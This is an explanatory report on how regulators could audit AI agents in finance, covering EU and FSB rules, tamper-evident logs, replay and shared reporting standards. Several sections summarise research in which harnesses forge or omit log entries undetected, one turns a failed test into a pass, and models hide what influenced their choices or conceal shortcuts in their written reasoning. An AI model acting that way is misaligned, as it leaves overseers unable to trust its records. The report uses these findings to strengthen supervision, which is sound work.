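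None of these duties applies to lenders yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Systems already on the market before then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A credit agent marketed before then could stay exempt from the logging rules for years, though frequent updates would make the exemption hard to defend.

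### What the Financial Stability Board asks for

International guidance covers the uses that the AI Act leaves out. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published its final report on responsible AI adoption on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the report's twelve practices, from board oversight to managing outside suppliers. The practices apply to all types of financial institution but are voluntary, and firms may adapt them to their size and risks.

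The final version puts more weight on human approval than the June draft did. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. In the worked case, a trigger for purchases above £5,000 would have let the £4,800 purchase through without human approval, but a trigger for product data more than 90 days old would have stopped it, because the supplier had last updated the charge 97 days earlier. For an audit, the firm would have to record which triggers were in force and how the agent tested each one, including those that did not fire.

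Not all regulators see human approval as the main safeguard. In May, executives of the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). The two positions are compatible if firms require approval only for the riskiest actions and hold a named manager accountable for the rest. That manager would need records of the actions that nobody approved, because no colleague would remember reviewing them.

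The FSB also dropped its draft suggestion that firms adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final text instead warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, The Express Tribune reports. The change makes sense for auditors, because personnel controls assume someone who can be questioned later. In its comments to the FSB, JPMorgan Chase asked for records that separate an agent's actions from those of humans and ordinary software. If an agent places orders under an employee's login, the records don't separate its orders from the employee's.

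The FSB's June draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) covers much of the logging that the binding rules leave out. It recommended that firms give each agent its own identifier and keep audit trails of agents' transactions. Firms would also document key intermediate steps, which may include the agent's reasoning at each point where it decided alone, the data and tools it used, the final outcome and the agent's own assessment of whether it had succeeded. For generative and agentic AI, the records would also include versions of prompts, model parameters and logs of the model's written reasoning. DIGIT reports that the FSB added further considerations on agentic AI, documentation and transparency when it revised the draft before October.

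In the worked case, such records would have preserved the supplier's reply, the instructions and the model's settings. The agent's own account of its success, such as "bought a fund within the charge limit", would be further evidence that it had not ignored the limit.

However, the draft calls for enhanced logs "where appropriate" to support the firm's own risk management and help its staff understand what an agent did. Its passages on logging set no retention period or common format. A firm could delete detailed logs after a month, once its engineers had finished with them, and still believe it was following the guidance.

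Much of the draft's other advice on documentation concerns inventories, which are central lists of a firm's AI systems. Some large banks record each agent's identifier, the tools it can use and its guardrails, and a few certify agents for use within set boundaries. Other banks that use less AI still keep their inventories in spreadsheets. An inspector could learn from an inventory that the investment agent had access to the fund list and permission to trade. This would be a good place to start, but the inventory would contain nothing about the run on 5 October.

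A firm may also have no access to the settings of a model it rents from a supplier. The draft proposed a contract requiring the vendor to provide timely information, along with controls to compensate for what the firm cannot see. A large bank can probably negotiate such terms, but a small adviser buying a standard product has less bargaining power.

### Are new rules needed?

UK regulators have studied AI in finance for about a decade without writing a separate rulebook for it. Latham & Watkins' *The AI revolution* traces the FCA's early work to a 2016 paper on big data in insurance, followed by a 2019 survey of machine learning that it ran with the Bank of England. According to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*, the FCA told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it would keep relying on the Consumer Duty, the Senior Managers Regime and the rules on operational resilience. Addleshaw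 Goddard, a law firm that compared the output of five UK bodies, also describes the FCA's position as no new AI rules.

The case for this approach is that rules about results still apply when technology changes. A duty to keep sufficient records covers paper files, recorded calls and agents, whereas a list of required log entries written in 2023 would probably have missed agents' memory and tool calls. Mills says that none of the firms that contributed to his review argued for changing the accountability model under the Senior Managers Regime. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects that regime and the Consumer Duty to stay as they are, with clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI.

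Mills judges the current framework to be sound, but in his foreword he doubts that full autonomy would fit it. He also recommends monitoring the move towards autonomous models and adapting the rules as it happens. His judgement therefore applies best to the kinds of agents that firms mostly use now.

The Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, was far more critical. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), it accused the regulators and the Treasury of a wait-and-see approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It mainly asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on what senior managers must do to show that they are in control.

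The committee and the FCA are closer than the criticism suggests, because the committee asked the FCA to explain its existing rules and did not ask for a separate AI code. They mostly disagree about whether firms can work out what the present rules require, and the committee has industry support on this. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carried an analysis by Latham & Watkins, reported that firms welcomed the absence of AI-specific regulation but struggled to apply the existing framework to new situations. In *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, the lobby group TheCityUK reported that some members wanted non-binding examples from the FCA, while others wanted any clarification to be based on clearly defined problems supported by evidence.

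The FCA responded on 19 October with examples of good and poor practice. LawFuel lists the three areas of focus as the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Record-keeping is not one of them, but the lawyers advise firms to be ready to produce evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations in each area.

The FCA's preference for broad duties looks reasonable for most of what an agent does. A supervisor can judge after the event whether a recommendation was suitable or a manager took reasonable steps, and firms can learn from the result. Broad duties suit logging less well, because a later ruling that a firm's records were insufficient cannot restore what it never stored. Firms that misjudge what to store will also tend to store too little, since that is cheaper and leaves less for a claimant's lawyer to find.

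This is a reason for the FCA to set a short list of minimum records, which it could probably do without a new law. SYSC 9 already requires records sufficient for supervision, so the FCA could state what "sufficient" means when an agent gives advice or moves money. Based on the worked case, the list would include the mandate check, the client facts used, each tool's request and reply, the model version and instructions, and any refused attempts. Firms would have to keep these records for at least six years to match the ombudsman's ordinary time limit, and longer for pensions. The FCA could let firms choose their own models, software and storage, and could revise the list as agents change.

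## How far can a regulator trust an agent's log?

A list of minimum records would specify what a firm has to store, but the firm would still be writing the evidence about itself. In the worked case, the inspector cleared the agent of ignoring its limit because the stored reply from the data supplier gave Fund A's charge as 0.45%. Suppose the supplier had sent 0.62% and the agent had bought the fund anyway. An employee could shift the blame from the firm to the supplier by changing 0.62% to 0.45% in the log after the complaint arrived.

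A log can be misleading even when the firm is honest. The software may have failed to record some events, the agent's written reasoning may not match what drove its choice, and running the agent again on the same inputs may produce a different purchase.

### Detecting altered entries

The usual protection against editing is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a sound method, it is practically impossible to find a second text that gives the same code. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code however long the text is.

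A hash on its own protects little, because someone who edits an entry can calculate a new hash for it. A hash chain therefore copies each entry's hash into the next entry. The table shows three entries from a log in which the supplier did send 0.62%. The four-character codes are invented and stand in for real hashes.

| Entry | Contents | Hash of previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client's facts: £31,000 in cash, investing for ten years | 0000 | a41c |
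| 2 | Fund data: Fund A charges 0.62% | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | Order: buy £4,800 of Fund A | 7be2 | d90f |

*aiAuthZ* (2026) proposes a system for controlling what agents may do. The system calculates each log entry's hash from the entry's contents, its sequence number and the previous entry's hash. If the employee changes 0.62% to 0.45% in entry 2 and recalculates that entry's hash, it becomes, say, 31c8. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, 7be2, so anyone who checks the chain finds a break there.

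The employee can repair the break by putting 31c8 into entry 3 and recalculating that entry's hash. Even if a million entries followed, a computer could recalculate their hashes in seconds. The rewritten chain would be consistent, but it would end in a different hash. An outsider who had received d90f on 5 October could tell that someone had changed the log. Without such an outsider, nobody would notice the rewrite. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about any log that a firm runs itself, and suggests depositing the hash with a timestamping service, in a public log or on a blockchain.

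A regulator could also be the outsider who receives the hashes. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes and reveals nothing useful about clients, so thousands of firms could each send one every day. A firm that sent its hash at midnight could still rewrite its record of the 09:00 purchase until then. If the firm changed the log after sending the hash, the hash would show only that the log had changed, so the inspector would have to find the original figure elsewhere.

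To check a chain, an inspector must work through all its entries, even when they want only one client's records and should not see the rest. A Merkle tree lets them check one entry without seeing the others. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry belongs to the tree, the firm supplies that entry and one neighbouring hash from each level, or 20 hashes for about a million entries. The inspector uses these to recalculate the root and compares it with the one the firm lodged earlier. Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that identify secure websites, uses such a tree. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) applies the idea to agents, with encrypted contents that a firm can disclose one event at a time.

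Data protection law may oblige a firm to erase a client's details, even from a log designed to be unalterable. In *aiAuthZ* the hashes cover short digests of the contents, so the firm can make the contents unreadable and the chain will still verify. An inspector who arrived after the erasure could prove that the agent's limit check had taken place and passed, but she could not see the charge it had used. The firm would therefore need to wait until the client's deadline for complaining had passed before erasing the details.

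### The SEC's storage rule

SEC rule 17a-4 already requires US brokers to protect their electronic records from alteration. For 25 years the rule accepted only storage that nobody could overwrite or erase, known as "write once, read many". The SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements* associates that format with the era when people burned CDs.

In October 2022 the SEC added a second option, which lets a broker change or delete a record if its system keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail from which someone can recreate the original. Brokers have had to comply with the amended rule since May 2023. According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a staff guide, the trail must include every modification and deletion, its time and, where applicable, the individual who made it. An employee could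 still change 0.62% to 0.45%, but the system would have to keep the old figure and the employee's name. If an agent edited its own record, there might be no individual to name.

The audit-trail option covers less than an auditor of agents would want, because it applies only to final records that the rules already require, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022). For example, brokers must protect their daily list of purchases and sales, but not each update to it during the day. The purchase of Fund A would be on that list and so would be protected. The supplier's reply would be protected only if another rule required the broker to keep it, and it is uncertain whether one does.

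### Finding entries that are missing

Hash chains, Merkle trees and unalterable storage protect a log entry only after the software has written it. If the software never records the supplier's reply, the chain goes directly from the client's facts to the order and still passes verification. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its design goals for this reason.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this problem on coding agents. The software that runs an agent, called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the log. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness and then made it write false logs in 28 runs. In 14 runs, it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain still passed verification in all 28 runs.

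Logs can also lose entries by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several together, the harness rejected them and prompted the model to send just one, but it recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. This and a similar fault left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model. In a financial firm, the missing entries could be rejected attempts that show whether an agent tried to get around a limit.

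An inspector is unlikely to spot such gaps by reading carefully. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs and asked AI models and people to identify the altered logs. One model identified 49% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the untouched logs. Another identified 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the untouched logs. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, identified 37% of the altered logs.

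These results matter for the FCA's plan to supervise firms with AI. The same models correctly named the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs, but all of them overestimated how much of their evidence had support beyond the agent's own words. An AI supervisor might therefore describe a log fluently and mostly correctly without noticing that someone had falsified part of it.

A second record, written by separate software, worked much better. The researchers logged all traffic between the harness and the model, along with the programs that ran and the files that changed, and compared this record with the harness's log. Anything found only in the second record was an omission, and anything found only in the harness's log was an invention or an alteration. In a test with the comparison rules fixed in advance, the method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched logs.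 In an earlier test, it caught 109 of 115 but also flagged 37 of 115 untouched logs until the researchers extended its list of exceptions. A supervisor should expect to spend time adjusting such rules to each log format. The tests used only short programming tasks, lasting at most seven minutes.

None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. In finance, a regulator can compare the agent's log with other records, because a purchase passes through other companies that keep their own books. Suppose the firm's log shows one purchase for the client in October, of £4,800, and its hash chain verifies. The client's bank records show two payments to the trading platform, one of £4,800 and one of £3,000. If the agent made both, it moved £7,800 and broke the £5,000 limit, and the firm's log omits the £3,000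 payment.

The bank's record may not show who made the second payment. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a similar case in which a mail server shows four emails from an agent's account but the agent's signed log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao draws no conclusion until another record identifies the sender. The same doubt would arise about the payment if the client sometimes makes payments himself, unless the bank and the platform store the agent's identifier with each instruction.

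Breaches are easier to prove than compliance. If a firm says that its agent never exceeded a client's monthly limit, one reliable record of a month above the limit refutes it. To confirm the statement, an inspector would need outside records that would have shown any breach, including one on a platform the firm never mentioned. Zhao proves that the firm's own log isn't enough. Two versions of October could have identical logs even though, in one, the agent broke the limit with a payment that the log omits. Anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict on both, so a finding that the firm kept to the limit would be wrong for one of them.

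The outside records most relevant to the £4,800 purchase would expose different omissions.

| Record held outside the firm | What it could expose | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Bank or payment system | Payments missing from the log | Who gave the instruction, if the client uses the same account |
| Trading platform or fund manager | Orders that the log omits or misstates | Orders that the firm's software refused before they left |
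| Data supplier | Missing requests and altered replies | How the agent used the reply |
| Model provider | Missing or altered messages to and from the model | Whether the information the model received was true |

The model provider's copy is useful because the firm cannot edit it. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their second record exactly. However, they also showed how a harness could get round such a check. In further runs, they made the harness change a failed software test to a pass before the model saw the result, so the record of model traffic contained the same false result as the log. Only the record of the programs that had run revealed the change, and it did so in all 11 runs with a failure to hide. Similarly, if a firm changed 0.62% to 0.45% before passing the supplier's reply to its agent, the model provider's copy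 would match the firm's log. The inspector would need the supplier's own copy to discover the change.

She would also need to act quickly and have the power to request records from a company that her agency may not supervise. The client complained five weeks after the purchase, by which time a model provider that deleted stored calls after 30 days would no longer have had the records.

Some events, such as a limit check or an order that the firm's own software refused, leave no trace outside the firm. Zhao recommends that each firm name a second system, such as a permissions server that the agent cannot control, to record consequential actions. A different team could run it. Its record would be weaker evidence than a bank's because one employer controls both teams, but a dishonest manager would have to falsify both records consistently.

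### Does the written reasoning match what drove the choice?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a firm may store that text in the log. For the October purchase it might read, "The client wants charges under 0.5% and is investing for ten years. Fund A is the cheapest at 0.45%." The explanation is plausible, but the model may have chosen Fund A for another reason, such as its position at the top of the list.

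Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*). They planted hints to the answer in multiple-choice questions and picked out the cases where the model changed its answer to follow the hint. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Developers have since replaced both models.

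Later work suggests that how often a model acknowledges a hint in its reasoning depends on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If financial agents behaved similarly, their reasoning would be more likely to mention a suspicious instruction than an innocent detail that influenced the decision.

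In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) asked seven models to make everyday consumer choices, such as which flight to book, and then added an irrelevant remark, for example that one airline had faced criticism over its labour practices. The remark changed the model's choice in 31% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. A second AI model then read the reasoning to judge whether the remark had played a part. It detected the influence in only 16% of the changed choices, even though the researchers had told it which remark to look for, which an inspector would seldom know.

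When the researchers told the models to act on the remark and conceal its influence, the models often repeated the order in their reasoning, and detection rose to 62%. Detection also varied by task. For casual remarks, it was 57% when models gave ratings, such as to job applicants or essays, and 93% when they chose a software library for a coding task.

When Duzan and Stickland told the models to base their analysis on practical factors such as price and convenience, the remark changed their choices almost as often as before, but detection fell from 16% to 5%. This finding should concern firms most, because a careful compliance officer might write a similar instruction, such as telling an investment firm's agent to consider only charges, risk and time horizon. If the effect carries over, the stored reasoning would look more disciplined, but the client's passing comment that his brother owns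 Fund A would still sway the agent.

Training can also make the text less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end, so someone who relied on the text alone would have missed more than a third of them by then.

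According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26% during the run, while related words in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, their frequency stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. The result still gives regulators a reason not to grade firms on how proper their agents' reasoning looks, because firms and developers could respond by training for better-looking text.

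The newest models may provide less reasoning to read. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that the model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google described Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as harder to monitor than before, though still legible and informative. Developers may also withhold the full text, partly because competitors could train their own models on it. Anthropic's service returned only a summary of the reasoning for the Claude models that Duzan and Stickland tested. A firm that stores such a summary should label it as one, so that an inspector doesn't mistake it for the original.

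Written reasoning is still a useful source of leads. The sentence about Fund A contains the figure 0.45%, which would lead an inspector to the supplier's reply. If the text mentioned an instruction to favour the firm's own funds, she would have good reason to examine the agent's instructions, though she should examine them even without such a mention. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI thinks monitoring its agents' reasoning would probably have caught their unauthorised activity in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

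The text is also more informative when a model needs several steps to reach its answer. Duzan and Stickland rewrote some remarks so that they could affect the model's choice only if it connected a chain of facts, and detection rose from 12% to 51%. The reasoning behind a long mortgage affordability calculation may therefore reveal more than the reasoning behind a simple preference between two funds. An inspector can also check the calculation's arithmetic herself, whatever the model's reasons for starting it.

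### Can an inspector run the agent again?

Replay means running the same agent again on the recorded inputs. With conventional software this often reproduces a fault exactly, but a language model may give a different answer each time. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) attributes this variation to random sampling, rounding in arithmetic and differences between the machines that run the model.

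Sampling is usually the largest cause of differences between runs. A language model writes in small pieces, and at each step it gives every possible next piece a probability. The software then normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives Fund A 70% and Fund B 30% at the point where it names a fund, it will recommend Fund B in about three runs out of ten. A firm can set the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero so that the software always picks the most probable piece.

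Even at a temperature of zero, a model's answers may vary because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the machine adds the first pair first, and to 0.6 if it starts with the second pair. A provider's servers may add numbers in a different order when they are busy. If two funds are almost tied, a difference this small can reverse their ranking, and the agent's later actions then follow from the new choice.

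*LLM Output Drift* (2025) measured how much models' outputs vary between runs on financial tasks. At temperature zero, two small models gave identical outputs every time, while the much larger gpt-oss-120b did so in only 12.5% of runs. The sample was small, so the larger model's true rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 36%. A firm that needs repeatable answers may therefore prefer a small model for routine work, although it may give worse advice.

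Many of these differences are harmless. One of the paper's measures counts the character edits needed to turn one output into the other and divides by the length of the longer one. By that measure, "Buy Fund A" and "Buy Fund B" differ by 10%, although the client would own a different investment. Two client letters that recommend Fund A in different words could differ far more. The paper therefore counts changes in figures and cited sources separately. A supervisor judging suitability would compare the fund, the amount and the charge, and ignore the phrasing.

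Replay also requires the model that made the decision. Providers sometimes update a model without telling customers, so *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* recommends that firms tie their systems to a specific version and repeat their tests after any change. Using a fixed version helps with replay only while the provider still offers it. Providers often retire models within a few years, but a complaint may arrive six years after the advice, or even later if it concerns a pension. An inspector could then run only a newer model, and its answers would not show how the old one behaved.

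A firm that uses an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, can keep a copy for as long as it likes. To replay a decision, it would also need the surrounding software. *LLM Output Drift* recorded the settings for each trial and the versions of the operating system, software libraries and model. During a replay, the firm would have to give the agent the supplier's reply from 5 October instead of today's fund list, and disconnect the trading platform so that the agent could not buy anything.

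Suppose the firm has kept all this and the inspector runs the October decision 100 times. The agent buys Fund A in 83 runs, buys Fund B in 12 and asks for human approval in five. She can conclude that the purchase was typical of this agent in this situation, but she cannot tell why the original run ended with Fund A, because the log does not record the random draws and rounding that produced it. Some software lets a firm fix and record the seed, a number that determines the random draws, but rounding can still differ between runs.

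Replays can easily miss rare faults. If the agent exceeds its limit in one run out of 200, there is a 61% chance that 100 replays will show no breach. The inspector would need about 600 replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Yet if the agent made 10,000 purchases a month, it would exceed its limit about 50 times a month.

Replay is more informative when the inspector changes one input and compares the results. She could replace 0.45% with 0.62% in the supplier's reply and run the decision another 100 times. If the agent never bought Fund A, she would have good evidence that it normally respects the limit and that the wrong figure mattered. She could also remove an instruction to favour the firm's own funds and see whether the agent bought Fund A less often. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) uses a similar approach on loan applications, looking for characteristics that change a model's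 decisions but do not appear in its reasoning.

The parts of an agent that run as conventional software can be replayed reliably. A program that checks whether 0.45% is below 0.5% will give the same answer in six years. Firms therefore have good reason to enforce fixed limits on charges and amounts with such programs, and to let the language model choose among the funds that pass.

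## How could audit trails be made comparable between firms?

A supervisor might be unable to compare thirty firms' logs of how their agents chose Fund A, even if every log were complete and accurate. One firm's software labels the data supplier's answer "tool result", another's labels it "observation", and a third's leaves it unlabelled in a long transcript. The firms store the same 0.45% fund charge as 0.45, 0.0045 or 45 (in hundredths of a percentage point). An inspector investigating one complaint can ask the firm what its labels mean. But to count how many agents relied on the same wrong charge, a supervisor would need thirty translation programs, and would have to rewrite them whenever a firm changed its software.

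A common standard would let firms translate their audit records into a shared format once, at the source. Finance already has one for trades. Since 2018, reports to EU and UK regulators have included a code for the person or algorithm responsible for each trade. Eight years of use show fairly well what such a standard can achieve and where it fails.

### What a standard would have to fix

Firms first need a shared list of event types, such as a mandate check, a request to a tool, the tool's reply, a refusal, a human approval and an order. UK trading venues already use a similar list to record whether each order was new, changed, cancelled, rejected, or partly or fully carried out. Firms also need to define each type the same way. If one firm logs a failed limit check as a refusal and another logs it as an ordinary check, the first firm's agents will appear to behave worse.

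Each field then needs a unit and a definition. "Charge: 0.45%", for example, could mean the management fee or the total annual cost. Empty fields also need rules, because a blank approval field may mean that the purchase needed no approval, or that somebody approved it but the software didn't record the approval. Transaction reports have had this problem with option strike prices, where a firm might enter zero because it could not yet determine the price. New UK rules provide separate codes for "pending" and "not applicable".

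Audit trails need identifiers for the firm, the agent, the model and the mandate. Firms already have the legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that is unique to each organisation and works across borders. Agents, models and mandates have no equivalent, so the standard would have to specify who issues their identifiers and which changes require a new one. An agent may behave quite differently after its instructions are rewritten, and records under its old identifier would not show the change.

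Clock accuracy determines whether a supervisor can put events from different companies in order. UK rules limit how far the clocks of trading venues and their members can differ from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The limit is 100 microseconds for high-frequency trading, one millisecond for most other electronic trading and one second for trades agreed by voice. One second would be too loose for agents, because two clocks that are each within a second of UTC can differ by two seconds, and in the worked case the mandate check and the reading of the client's facts were only one second apart. A millisecond would be ample, and most firms' servers can achieve it at little cost.

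Each task needs a single reference code that stays with it from company to company. The client's assistant, the firm's planning agent, the supplier's research agent and the trading platform would all store this code, so an inspector could search for it to collect all four sets of records. Numbering the events and recording which event triggered which would preserve their order even if a clock were wrong.

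Addleshaw Goddard lists much the same evidence for an end-to-end audit system as the worked case required, from the customer's identity to any later challenge. A standard would also have to specify how to record each item. The sample below is a single entry from the October purchase, the data supplier's reply stating Fund A's charge. The codes are invented.

| Field | Sample value | What the standard has to settle |
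|---|---|---|
| Event type | Reply from a tool | The list of types and the boundaries between them |
| Time | 2026-10-05 08:00:04.212 UTC | Time zone, precision and permitted clock error |
| Task reference | 7c1e90ab | Who issues it, and the duty to pass it on unchanged |
| Event number | 5, triggered by 4 | Numbering without gaps |
| Firm | LEI of the investment firm | Which firm to name when several take part |
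| Agent | INV-07, instance 2291 | When a changed agent needs a new code |
| Model | Provider, model name and exact version | Whose version name to use |
| Instructions | Version 14 | Whether a change of one word makes a new version |
| Client and mandate | C-88213; M-20417, version 1 | How to express limits, expiry and withdrawal |
| Source | LEI of the data supplier | How to name a source that has no LEI |
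| Content | Fund A, total annual charge, 0.45%, as at 2026-06-30 | Units and definitions |
| Full reply | Location and hash of the stored copy | How long the copy must stay available |

The timestamp is 08:00 UTC, although the agent ran at 09:00 local time, because British clocks were an hour ahead of UTC on that date. A firm that logged local time would seem to have received the reply an hour after the supplier sent it.

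With entries like this from thirty firms, a supervisor could search for Fund A, this supplier and a charge of 0.45%, and list every purchase based on the wrong figure. She would not have to read any client conversations.

### Algorithm codes in transaction reports

When an investment firm in the EU or the UK trades a share, bond or other instrument available on a trading venue, it normally has to report the trade to its regulator by the end of the next working day. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) sets out the detailed EU rules, which the UK kept after Brexit. The European Commission included algorithms in the rules because they, like people, may be responsible for market abuse when they make investment decisions.

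A report has separate fields for the investment decision and for execution. Suppose one program at a firm decides to buy shares in a supermarket chain, and another decides when and on which exchange to trade. The first program's code goes in the decision field and the second's in the execution field. If a human fund manager chose the shares, her national identifier goes in the decision field instead.

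Firms make up the codes themselves. The FCA's new rules (2026) allow up to 50 characters and keep three conditions from the EU regime. Each code must be unique to the set of computer code or trading strategy that makes up the algorithm, whichever markets it trades in. The firm must use the code consistently for that algorithm or version, and can never reassign it to another. If several people or algorithms shared in a decision, the firm names the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance. The FCA expects any person named to have had some practical involvement, so a firm should not simply enter a senior manager who never sees individual trades.

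Firms can also pass these codes to each other. When one firm sends an order to another and relies on it to report the trade, the European Commission requires the first firm to send the client's details and the code for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision. In other cases, each firm reports its own part. ESMA gives an example in which one firm trades through another firm's algorithm. Only the algorithm's owner reports its code, and the other firm identifies its own trader or algorithm.

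Order records show what happened before a trade. Trading venues store the same decision and execution codes with each order, number every event in sequence and timestamp it under the clock rules. High-frequency trading firms also keep similar records. Venues keep their records and provide them when the FCA asks, whereas in the US the Consolidated Audit Trail collects order data centrally.

Together, these records let a supervisor trace trades to a particular program. Suppose a share price jumps just before the close on five days, and the FCA finds 400 purchases across three venues by the same firm with the same decision code. It can ask that firm about one program instead of interviewing dozens of traders. The FCA describes transaction reports as critical to its surveillance for market abuse in *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026), the policy statement that accompanies the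 new rules, and says it uses them extensively every day. It does not report how often the algorithm codes have helped to solve a case, so their separate value is harder to judge.

### What the codes leave out

The regime would probably have missed the £4,800 purchase, because investors buy most ordinary funds from the fund manager rather than on a trading venue, and those purchases produce no transaction report. If Fund A had been an exchange-traded fund listed in London, the firm would have reported the price, the quantity, the client and a code for the agent, but not the client's limit, the supplier's figure or the agent's instructions.

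Advice leaves a larger gap. A firm has to identify the decision-maker only when it trades for itself or under a client's discretionary mandate. If an agent recommends a share and the client agrees, the client has made the decision. The field for the firm's decision-maker then stays blank, so the agent's code doesn't appear even if a thousand clients follow the same recommendation.

The codes also don't show what different firms have in common. Two firms that rent the same agent from the same supplier would give it unrelated codes, because each firm invents its own. Each field holds only one code, so a firm that uses a chain of five agents enters only the one it considers primarily responsible. An agent that trades on its own should count as an algorithm for the execution field, because the FCA's definition of an algorithm includes any system that automatically executes transactions without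 human intervention. It is less clear whether rewriting an agent's instructions creates a new "set of code or trading strategy" and therefore requires a new code.

Existing shared references do not always match. Venues give each trade an identification code, which both parties are supposed to copy into their reports. In a sample from the second quarter of 2025, the FCA found that 83% of codes matched. A year later, 87% did. About one code in eight still failed to match eight years after the regime began, even though the process involved only one handover. If a reference for an agent's task were passed on correctly at each handover 87% of the time, and failures were independent, it would remain correct after four handovers only 57% of the time.

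Investment firms blamed the venues' inconsistent formats, and many wanted the FCA to require a single complete code in a clearly labelled field. Venues replied that one format would disrupt their systems. The FCA left the rule as it was and promised closer monitoring. For AI agents, it would be better to set a standard format before thousands of firms have built their systems around different ones.

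### How current reforms affect the codes

From 3 April 2028, UK reports will have 52 fields instead of 65, and the FCA (2026) expects the industry's annual cost to fall from £493 million to about £385 million. The reports will keep the decision and execution codes. Venues that report on behalf of foreign firms will still have to identify algorithms, but they will no longer have to identify the individuals who made decisions, partly because venues do not oversee those people and often get their details wrong.

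The FCA is replacing two fields for the country of a branch, which firms interpreted differently and persistently got wrong, with a yes-or-no question about whether the buyer or seller is a client. It is also removing five other indicators because they provided little supervisory value. A standard for agents that began with a hundred fields would probably lose some of them for the same reasons.

The EU is moving more slowly. In June 2025 ESMA decided not to amend the current reporting standards piecemeal, according to RegAlert's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025). It began a wider review instead, which ended in July 2026 with a plan to let firms report each trade once rather than under several overlapping laws. ESMA (2026) expects the plan could save up to €1 billion a year. The new system could be in place by the second half of 2031, according to Linklaters'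 *ESMA’s final report proposes annual net cost savings*.

Regulators could use these redesigns to add a few facts about agents, such as the supplier of an algorithm, while firms are already rebuilding their systems. The FCA and the Bank of England set up an industry taskforce in July 2026 to plan the longer-term UK framework. Its guiding principles include collecting data only where needed, and the whole exercise aims to cut costs, so a proposal for extra fields would need a specific supervisory use. Even then, transaction reports could hold only a small part of an agent's audit trail, and the rest would need a separate standard.

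### The candidate technical standards

Several groups are writing standards that cover parts of an agent's record, though none of them set out to serve financial supervisors.

ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for AI systems in general. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes it as covering common capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the standard had reached its final draft by June 2026. An earlier entry in iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gave June 2027 as the date for European publication.

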